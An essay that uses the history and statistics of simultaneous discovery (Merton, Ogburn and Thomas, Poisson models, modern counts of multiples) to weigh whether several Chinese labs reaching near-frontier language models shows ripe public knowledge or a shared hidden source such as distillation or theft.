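# Simultaneous discovery and the source of Chinese AI capability: what the success of several labs at once can and cannot show

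## What happened in the Chinese labs, and what could explain it?

Simultaneous discovery occurs when two or more parties working separately make the same discovery or invention. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a "multiple", and a discovery made by only one party a "singleton". Historians and sociologists have argued for about a century that multiples are a sign that the parts of an advance were within reach of many capable groups, so several of them put the parts together at around the same time.

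The argument has recently gained a political use. Since late 2024, several Chinese companies have released large language models (programs that write text and, increasingly, carry out computer work) close in ability to the best American ones. People could have attributed a single company's success to unusual talent or theft, but several companies succeeded within months of one another, which suggests that existing knowledge had put the advance within reach of many labs. A similar pattern would appear if the companies had all drawn on one hidden source, and US agencies now accuse six Chinese developers of doing this by training on the outputs of American models without disclosing it.

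### The developers and their releases

Gul argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that the American frontier is mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China build competitive models. Many of the Chinese developers are start-ups or parts of companies better known for other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models) grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, MiniMax and StepFun are start-ups. The online retailer Alibaba makes Qwen; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao; Tencent, the company behind WeChat, makes Hy; and the phone maker Xiaomi has made MiMo models only since 2025. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and, according to Gul, trained it without any Nvidia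 hardware.

To compare the labs' models with the frontier, we can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, seven points represent roughly half a year of progress. The table shows the releases that brought five developers near the frontier, and the latest release from each, in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

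| Release | Model (developer) | Score | Best US model on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 133.1 | o1, 142.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 |
| 12 Feb 2026 | MiniMax-M2.5 (MiniMax) | 146.8 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 |
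| 7 Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 150.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 |
| 1 Jun 2026 | MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 147.8 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 152.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| 2 Aug 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 156.4 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| 13 Aug 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (DeepSeek) | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |

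These five trail the American frontier by different amounts. Measured from when an American model first reached the same score, Kimi K3 is a little over four months behind, Qwen 3.8 Max five, DeepSeek's August model six, GLM-5.2 seven and MiniMax-M3 nearly ten. Epoch's margins of error are about two points or more either way, so each of these figures could be off by a couple of months. Whether MiniMax counts as near the frontier is a judgement call, and anyone who argues from the number of successful labs has to say how large a gap they still count as near.

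Epoch's table has no scores for the other five companies, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, does cover Xiaomi. Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek each released a new flagship in one week of April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 on the firm's Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leader, scored 60. Releases this close in timing and score make people ask whether the labs' capability has a shared source.

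The evidence for Tencent and Meituan is mostly about usage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hy4 Preview was among the four most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Gul notes that Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three there within weeks. Popularity depends on price as well as ability, so these rankings are little evidence of how close the models are to the frontier. The case for ByteDance's Doubao rests on a Tsinghua professor's remark in China Daily, a state-owned paper, that it belongs to the global top tier. The only evidence for StepFun is that Gul lists it among the companies with their own model families.

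### Where they stand in December 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 appeared about half a year before analysts had expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, lists the two models at 163 and 158 on Epoch's index. Epoch's September data list them at 162.5 and 157.3, also about five points apart. The two sources probably differ slightly because Epoch recalculates its scores as results come in.

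Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparing these scores with K3's 157 is unfair and makes the gap look like more than a year, because Moonshot released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

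Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 55 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Kimi K2.6 had 54 in April, but its far stronger successor, K3, had only 44 by October (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between.

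Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, got round this by using another of the firm's scales, the Progress Index, which allows comparison over time. On 3 December Fable 5.2 scored 368 and K3.1 Pro 337, a level that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier. So the best Chinese model is about three months behind the best public American one, compared with an average of seven months that Epoch AI calculated for 2023 to the end of 2025. Raschka's measure shows a somewhat smaller gap for Moonshot than Epoch's does. It puts K3 95 days behind at release, while Epoch's scores imply about 130. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

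### How a developer trains a model, and what a rival could take

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a piece of text to compute a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it computes one for every "token", which is a word or a fragment of one.) Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of words through the model. At each word, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. By the end, the model has learned grammar, many facts and a good deal of programming. It can continue a text, but it is not yet very good at following instructions.

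Post-training deals with that. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of worked examples and on ratings of rival answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can make a large difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came three months after K3, is K3 with more post-training. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from K3's 13%. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was much smaller, from 47% to 52% by Franzen's figures.

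*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) distinguishes several things a rival could learn or take. (Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) One is methods, many of which are public. Those a company keeps to itself are called algorithmic secrets: the design of the model, the order and settings of the training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. Such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and researchers who change jobs often carry it in their heads. Another is training data, which include text from the internet but also expensive, carefully chosen examples and ratings. A rival could also take the weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes for a leading model. Whoever holds that file has the model's full abilities without needing the team, the months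 of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

Then there are the outputs, the answers a model gives to its users. They are the one item on the list that an American company hands over to paying customers all day long. (Computing chips are a further ingredient, but a stolen chip design is of little use to anyone who cannot get a leading-edge factory to make it.)

### Five explanations

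The least suspicious explanation is that the necessary knowledge was already widely available. Researchers publish papers, companies release code and models, and engineers share what they know. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a newcomer in 2026 has far more to build on than one in 2023 did. On this account, a company with good engineers, enough chips and enough money could get near the frontier without taking anything improperly, and we would expect more than one to do so.

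Another explanation is that the labs trained their models on the outputs of American ones. This technique is called distillation, in which one model, the "teacher", supplies material for training another, the "student". In the form that Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Today, developers mostly use the teacher to make training data. They send it many questions or tasks, discard the bad answers and train their own model on the rest. Distillation is legitimate in itself. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models in their research. It becomes unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms, which forbid customers from using the outputs to build a competing model.

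Another possible explanation is that someone stole algorithmic secrets, which does happen. Toner recounts that in 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. She also recounts that in January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about chips, while working at Google. This was the first conviction under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI. Toner does not connect either case with any of the models in the table above.

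A model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, but Toner's list of known thefts includes no stolen weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 753 billion, so at least these three are not copies of one stolen file released under different names. It is harder to rule out that a lab privately used a stolen model as a teacher for its own. The lab could ask it any number of questions and see its full probabilities as well as its text, and the American company would have no account to close.

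The remaining possibility is that know-how passed between the Chinese labs themselves. The labs publish a great deal, and engineers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers, as they also do in California. This explanation can also combine with the others. Suppose one lab distils an American model and releases its own weights, and four competitors learn from the release. All five improve, but only the first has used the American model directly, and the other four may not know that their improvement traces back to it.

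People often run distillation and espionage together under the word "theft", but they have little in common beyond the victim. A company that distils goes in by the front door. It opens accounts, perhaps under false names, and pays for answers that the provider's system returns to any customer. A spy needs a break-in or an insider. The law differs too: Toner describes distillation against a provider's terms as a breach of contract, whereas taking secrets or weights is theft of trade secrets, which can be a federal crime. (The line is a little blurred. If distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, Toner thinks a court could potentially treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.)

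The most important difference here between stealing weights, stealing secrets and distillation is what the developer gets. With stolen weights, it gets everything the model can do. With stolen secrets, it gets methods, which it must still apply using its own data and chips. With distillation, it gets samples of the teacher model's output, from which a student model can learn much of the teacher's behaviour. The developer still needs its own pre-trained model, computing power, and people who know how to train the model, so distillation can shorten or skip some phases of the work but not the rest.

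A lab could have relied on all five in different proportions. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but finds it unlikely that distillation is the only or even the main reason they keep up, and adds that public information is not enough to determine how much it contributes. SCSP is far more alarmed, but it also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

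Ripe knowledge is itself a common source, because all of these companies build on the same public research. They all use the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they read the same papers and downloaded the same models. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that the labs had a source in common. The dispute is over whether the public source or a hidden one explains their success. In practice, that depends on whether these labs would have got as close, as soon, without the hidden one.

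## What did Ogburn, Thomas and Merton think simultaneous discovery showed?

The argument that simultaneous discoveries show knowledge was ripe for them began as an argument about genius. In the early twentieth century, many writers explained inventions by the inborn gifts of inventors, and some explained the achievements of whole nations by heredity. In *The Superorganic* (1917), the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber rejected both explanations. He argued that large populations all produce gifted people at about the same rate, so talent cannot explain why people make a discovery in one century and not another. He attributed the difference to the stock of knowledge that gifted people grow up with. A hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers, he argued, would have added less to science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

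Simultaneous discovery was Kroeber's favourite evidence. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. In 1900 three botanists, each working alone, rediscovered the laws of heredity within a few weeks of each other. Gregor Mendel had published these laws in 1865, but other biologists had ignored them. Kroeber was certain that if all three botanists had missed the laws, six other people would have announced them within another year. He gave no way to check this, and his essay is more a list of examples than a study.

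### The list of 148

Five years later, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They went through histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, biology, psychology and mechanical invention, and listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Ninety have only two claimants, and the telescope has the most, with nine.

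Ogburn and Thomas gave a conditional yes to the question in their title, "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They argued that an invention requires existing tools, materials and ideas, and people able to combine them. Ability hardly varies from one generation to the next, so capable people are always available. The tools, materials and ideas do vary, because knowledge accumulates, and once they are all present the invention should follow, regardless of who makes it. Ogburn argued that the existing culture, rather than necessity, is the mother of invention. Parents in earlier centuries needed a way to stop their babies dying at least as much as modern parents do, but that need did not produce the medicine.

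The electric railway, for example, requires a car on a track, an electric motor and a supply of current. By the 1830s railways were spreading and batteries were three decades old, and Ogburn and Thomas date the rival claims to the electric motor between 1830 and 1835. They list six claimants for the electric railway, not all with dates, and the dates they give run from 1835 to 1851. So somebody combined the parts almost as soon as the motor was available, and several others did so over the next decade and a half.

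But the early electric railways ran on batteries, which were expensive, and they did not become a business. Further down, the list has six claimants for the self-exciting dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical power into cheap current, all around 1866 and 1867. It then has four for the trolley car, all in the 1880s. The dynamo was the second missing part, and a second cluster of inventors followed it. The theory is at its best here because it explains why nobody ran a successful trolley in 1840, though it does not explain why the trolley took another fifteen years after the dynamo.

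### Merton's stronger version

Merton took up the subject about forty years later, working from 264 multiples. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes them as "similar discoveries having been made by scientists working independently of one another". Independence is therefore part of the definition. If two people publish the same result, a historian must establish that neither got it from the other before counting the case as a multiple. The fact that both succeeded does not show that they worked independently.

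He added that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem, either because society needs a solution or because developments within the science have led them to it.

Merton made his boldest claim in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and said that singletons, discoveries made only once, are the cases that need a special explanation. One explanation is that publication can prevent a second discovery. A chemist who reads that somebody else has solved her problem stops working on it, and historians record a singleton. Ogburn had also noted that once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again.

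If that is right, we should find repeats where a discoverer kept quiet, and sometimes we do. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people went on to make them again. Scientists also behave as though a rival were close behind. Merton points to the secrecy in which they begin a project, their rush into print, and an American information service of the 1950s that existed partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a paper and then finding that someone else had done the work. (Fear of a rival is only weak evidence that there is one, of course.)

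Kroeber had given geniuses a rather small role in discovery, and Merton gave them a larger one. In Merton's account, other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. Galileo, for example, appears in seven of Ogburn and Thomas's 148 entries, including sunspots, the thermometer and the pendulum clock. The people listed with him are mostly different each time, so it would have taken several of them to replace him in all seven.

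Merton used the word "inevitable" more carefully than his predecessors. He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose twenty teams work separately on a problem, and each has a one in ten chance of solving it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the chance that two or more succeed is about 61%. Afterwards the solution looks inevitable, even though each team was likely to fail. With only two teams, the chance of any solution drops to 19%. Merton warned governments against cutting "wasteful duplication" in research because a discovery that is nearly certain with many people looking for it may become quite unlikely with one or two.

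### Were they the same discovery?

Each entry on the list depends on the judgement that two people found the same thing, and Ogburn and Thomas knew that this was the list's weak point. They included Kant and Laplace for the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though Laplace's version was more scientific, and Halley and Newton for the inverse-square law, though Halley may have contributed less. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 seemed too far from Harvey's in 1616. Where the histories of science disagreed, they followed the usual practice.

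Energy conservation is the best-known test of such judgements. Ogburn and Thomas credit it to five men between 1843 and 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn re-examined the case in 1959 and argued that the supposed co-discoverers had not said the same thing. In his account, they had started from different problems, and only later physicists, who already had the finished law, could see the early papers as versions of it. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule, under which an idea counts as someone's discovery only if it is part of the central message of their work. He used this rule to argue that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had not discovered Keynes's general theory at the same time as Keynes.

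Some of the entries are also hardly simultaneous. The entry for the principle of hydrostatics names Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. Another, for a theorem about hexagons, names Pascal in 1639 and Bessel in 1820. These fit Merton's definition, which includes rediscoveries, but they are poor evidence that knowledge became ripe at a particular moment.

A defender can reply that the theory never needed identical discoveries. Ogburn wrote that different histories may lead to what looks like the same invention, and borrowed the anthropologist Franz Boas's example that pottery may have grown out of basket-making in Arizona but need not have done so elsewhere. The argument depends on whether others would have made an equivalent discovery if one inventor had died young. Five men with five partial versions of energy conservation do suggest that the law was close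 to being discovered. Their differences even support the argument a little, because people who approach a problem differently are less likely to have copied one another.

The objection does show that the more loosely we describe an achievement, the more people count as having made it. The list has five claimants for "a steamboat", but there would be only one for Fulton's particular boat. "A language model within a few months of the frontier" is a very loose description, so more labs can meet it than could meet a precise one.

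### What can a list of striking cases prove?

In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of the book in which Ogburn reprinted the list, the psychologist Floyd Allport raised a different complaint. Ogburn had not listed the inventions that only one person had made, so readers had nothing to compare the 148 with. If histories of science contain 200 such inventions, duplication is common, but if they contain 20,000, it is rare.

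Ogburn had already answered this in the book. He thought a list of singletons would mean little because it could not show that nobody else would have made those inventions later. He was right, and Merton's point about publication is the same. But if multiples count in the theory's favour and singletons do not count against it, no list of either kind could show it to be wrong. The useful cases are those in which publication did not stop the search, such as Cavendish's, and there are far fewer of them. Later researchers turned to statistical models and systematic counts for this reason.

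Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* starts from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life and expected a very different result. Simultaneous discovery is about the closest historians of invention can get to such a replay, because two people start from much the same knowledge and we can see whether they reach the same result. The comparison works only if neither was following the other's work.

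### Can anyone recognise ripe knowledge beforehand?

If the only evidence that the time was ripe for a discovery is that somebody made it, then "it happened because the time was ripe" explains nothing. Kroeber makes this mistake with Mendel. He writes that people discovered the laws of heredity in 1900 because they could not have discovered them earlier, although Mendel had discovered them in 1865. Kroeber can keep his claim only by treating the year in which biologists accepted the laws as the year of discovery. He would then be judging whether the time was ripe by whether biologists accepted the laws, so his claim would fit any date.

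Ogburn admitted that nobody could describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to explain why the aeroplane had not come ten years earlier, or why people seem to have invented the wheel in only one place when rolling logs and tame animals were common. He said "chance" was a name for the part we do not know.

In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, the economist Jacob Schmookler (1962) argued that existing knowledge cannot by itself explain how long an invention takes to appear after its parts are available, or which of the many possible inventions people make. He compared patents for railway equipment with investment in American railways over about a century, and found that they rose and fell together. Railway share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Since patents usually turned one to three years after investment did, he doubted that waves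 of invention had caused the waves of investment. Inventors seemed to work on what they expected to be profitable. In the four industries he studied (railways, farming, paper and oil refining), he found no obvious sign that scientific discoveries had prompted the important inventions, though some of those inventions could not have existed without earlier chemistry. He called all these conclusions tentative.

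Demand can therefore produce simultaneous inventions from knowledge that has been available for decades. Without demand, such knowledge can go unused. *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* noted early in the twentieth century that two possible inventions may have very similar technical preconditions, yet only one ever appears. Matt Ridley cites the wheeled suitcase as an invention that came strangely late. Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on wheeled luggage in 1970, long after both wheels and suitcases were in use.

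Merton's version can explain much of this, because he required attention as well as knowledge, and a promising market attracts attention. But a late invention is then no longer evidence against the claim that inventions come when the knowledge is ripe, since one can always say that nobody was looking. The theory is more reliable for ruling inventions out, because someone who lists the necessary parts beforehand can often say with confidence that an invention is not yet possible. An engineer could have said in advance, for example, that nobody could build a practical aeroplane before there was a light, powerful engine. It is much harder to predict that an invention is about to appear, and Ogburn and Thomas themselves thought inventions could not be known in advance.

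### Several firms and one known goal

Under this theory, several companies trying to build the same kind of product should succeed at around the same time once the parts are available, and the loss of any one company should make little difference. More should succeed where more make a serious attempt, and some should try and fail. Their designs should also differ where more than one design works.

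A scientist who has lost the race usually moves on, which is how Merton explained singletons, but a company that sees a competitor's product has a stronger reason to make its own. It also benefits from knowing that the product is possible. Kroeber included the South Pole among his parallels because two expeditions reached it in one summer, but both knew where it was and wanted to get there first. Several arrivals at a known destination are less surprising than several people having the same new idea, so they are weaker evidence that conditions at the time made the idea likely to occur to people.

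The Chinese labs were also following models that American companies had already released. Ogburn called this "diffusion", meaning that a society takes over something another society already has. He thought it much easier and more common than invention. By his reasoning, we should expect borrowing to explain a good part of the labs' progress. But diffusion includes both learning from a published paper and secretly training a model on a rival's outputs, and Ogburn's argument gives no way to tell them apart.

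Merton knew that scientists copy. *Merton's sociology of science (2009)* describes how he traced fraud, plagiarism and quarrels over priority to the rewards that science gives for being first. In his 1963 paper he collected dozens of such quarrels to explain why scientists fight over credit, not to determine who had copied whom. In one of them, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca accepted that two other writers had reached his theory of the ruling class independently, but he never believed that Vilfredo Pareto had. Mosca explained that such a suspicion is hard to prove. In literature a thief takes the words, but in the social sciences the concept matters, and a clever borrower can change the words and add a little of his own.

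People can also copy without realizing it. Merton quotes Sigmund Freud, who looked into the origins of his own ideas and found that many he had thought original came from things he had read and forgotten. Neither Merton nor Ogburn and Thomas had a test to distinguish an unwitting or dishonest borrower from a true co-discoverer. They relied on what historians had concluded about each case, so if a borrower had deceived the historians, they would have listed the case as an independent discovery.

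## How common is simultaneous discovery, and are the discoverers really independent?

Luck can produce much the same pattern of repeated discoveries that Merton took as a sign that a discovery had been close to inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked readers to imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded men, each of whom grabs one apple at random. Some men grab the same apple, and many apples stay on the tree. The apples stand for possible discoveries, and the men for scientists who do not know what the others are working on.

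### Could luck produce the lists?

The number of hands on an apple very nearly follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that a rare event happens a certain number of times. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson introduced it in 1837, as *On the evolution of the concept of probability as a mirror* (2026) recounts. If there are λ hands per apple on average, the probability that an apple has exactly k hands on it is

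P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (0! is 1). Price's tree has one man per apple, so λ is 1. The probability that nobody takes a given apple is then e^(−1), or 37%. The probability that exactly one man takes it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Here are the numbers for the whole tree beside Merton's list of 264 multiples.

| Discoverers | Apples out of 1,000 | Merton's list |
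|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not known |
| 1 | 368 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is good for two, three and four discoverers, and worse for larger numbers. If the model is right, the top row matters most for Merton's argument, because it implies that scientists in any period miss more than a third of the discoveries open to them, even while they make a quarter of them more than once. So a long list of multiples would be compatible with a world in which no particular discovery was inevitable.

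In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises his tests of this idea, published from 1978 onwards. He found that the Poisson formula accounts for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large share of possible discoveries fail completely, and that luck matters so much that the theory of inevitable progress fares no better than the theory of great geniuses. In 1979 he compared luck, genius and the spirit of the times as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He examined variation in the number of discoverers, overall and within each field, and whether eminent scientists were more likely to take part in multiples and to make the discovery first. Luck explained the results best, followed by the spirit of the times.

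Luck and ripe knowledge are compatible explanations. λ is the average number of times people make a given discovery, and it presumably rises with what is already known and with how many people are trying. At a λ of 0.1, 90% of possible discoveries go unmade and only one in 200 is made more than once. At a λ of 3, 5% go unmade and 80% are made more than once. Knowledge can therefore make a discovery very likely even if who makes it depends on luck. Simonton himself eventually combined features of all three theories.

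In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that Price's blindfolds were unrealistic. Scientists hear about one another's results and, as Merton had noted, usually drop a problem once a rival has solved it, so each success should make another less likely. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a version of the Poisson model that includes this effect, which statisticians call negative contagion.

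The two models predict different amounts of spread. In a plain Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The variance is lower than the mean if one success discourages others, and higher if successes tend to occur together. Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance were nearly equal in his own data, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's, so the two models made almost the same predictions. The small difference between mean and variance was also the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner's model predicted, since successes tended slightly to occur together.

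That is a good reply about the shape of the lists, but it doesn't establish how many discoveries were never made. In another 1986 paper, Simonton simulated six versions of the process, which allowed in various ways for people running out of discoveries to make, for news of successes and failures, and for some discoveries being easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they gave different numbers of discoveries that were never made. The 37% in the table therefore comes from the simplest model, and no historian has observed it.

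More recently, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) disputed that the Poisson formula fits the data. The paper examined Merton's list, Simonton's later list of 1,434 multiples, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 cases found in citation records. In all four, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the formula predicts. Merton's list has 17 entries with five or more discoverers, while luck alone would give about four. The citation records are the weakest of the four sources because the index used to find the cases can completely hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out. The other three sources do not depend on that index.

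A likely reason for the long tail is that some possible discoveries attract much more interest than others. Suppose, to take made-up figures, that 80 of every 100 attract little interest and have a λ of 0.25, while the other 20 are highly sought after and have a λ of 4. The average is still 1, but 63% of discoveries now go unmade, compared with 37% if every discovery had a λ of 1, and 7% have five or more discoverers instead of 0.4%. Among the sought-after discoveries, only 2% go unmade and 91% are multiples, so Merton would be nearly right about them. He would be quite wrong about the rest, of which fewer than 3% are multiples.

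### How often do two people make the same discovery?

To calculate the rate of simultaneous discovery, we also need to count the discoveries that only one person or team made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several studies that include such a count, or something close to it.

The oldest study is a survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom ran in the spring of 1966. Of those who answered, 63% said somebody else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy reasons that if people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%.

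Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got almost the same answer from the records of the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional protein structures they work out. The bank usually keeps a structure confidential until the team publishes, so the records show when two teams were working on the same protein, or a closely related one, before either could read the other's paper. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of the proteins deposited between 1999 and 2017 were multiples. This is probably the best of the modern counts, because nearly every structure goes into the bank, including those from teams that were not first.

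Painter and colleagues (2020) instead looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers used. They found 3,488 such terms, and 197 of them (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of the papers that introduced the same term may have shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true figure is again around 2% or 3%.

Michaël Bikard's method finds simultaneous discoveries by looking at how scientists share out credit. If later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side in one set of brackets, the papers probably report the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. An account of the method in INSEAD Knowledge mentions three of these discoveries, for which scientists won Nobel Prizes in 1975, 1993 and 2019.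 But the search can only find papers with at least five citations each, and it needs the full text of at least three papers that cite both. This makes it much better for finding examples than for measuring how common simultaneous discovery is.

Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, an American patent went to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two groups applied for substantively the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had been first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this number by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets 0.02%, about a hundredth of the rate in academic papers. This overstates the rate, because it counts every decision as a true case of simultaneous invention. But the data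 also leave out inventors who saw a rival's product and never applied for a patent.

Patent examiners also reject applications for inventions that are already patented. They cited about 14% of a large sample of patents from 1999 to 2007 in rejections of this kind. Many of the rejected applicants only had to narrow their claims, and Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. Some of those reinventors may also have known about the earlier invention and adapted it.

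If these rates apply to discoveries in general, most work has no understudy. Clancy calculates that with a 2% or 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes an idea, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. (He assumes the yearly chance stays constant, which it may not.)

### Why do famous inventions have so many inventors?

Famous inventions, by contrast, often had rival inventors. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for rival inventors of each one. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

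The higher figure includes some fairly weak cases. Potter counted a written description if the idea could plausibly have worked, so Julius Lilienfeld, who patented something like a transistor in 1926 but probably never built one, counts as a second inventor. Potter also counted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did successfully. The 72 successes and near-successes are closer to what Merton had in mind. They include the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s. The rates hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and Potter saw no clear change over the 170 years.

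The obvious reason for the gap between 3% and 38% is that more people look for things that matter. Hill and Stein tested this on proteins by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers there already were about it. The proteins with the highest predictions attracted far more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers on structures that several teams had solved also collected more citations over the next five years, 26 on average against 17 for the others.

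A modest rise in the yearly chance that somebody else has an idea makes a big difference over time. If that chance is 10% for an important idea, the chance that nobody else has it within twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the major developments in science and technology were fairly likely to happen anyway, while the details could easily have been different. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and its overall rate of multiples is still high, though he did not calculate a separate rate for them and calls this weak evidence.

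Fame probably inflates Potter's figure as well, because historians look harder for the rivals of Edison and Bell than for people who nearly invented something minor. Potter says much the same about his sources, which is why he doubts that anyone could repeat the exercise with minor inventions.

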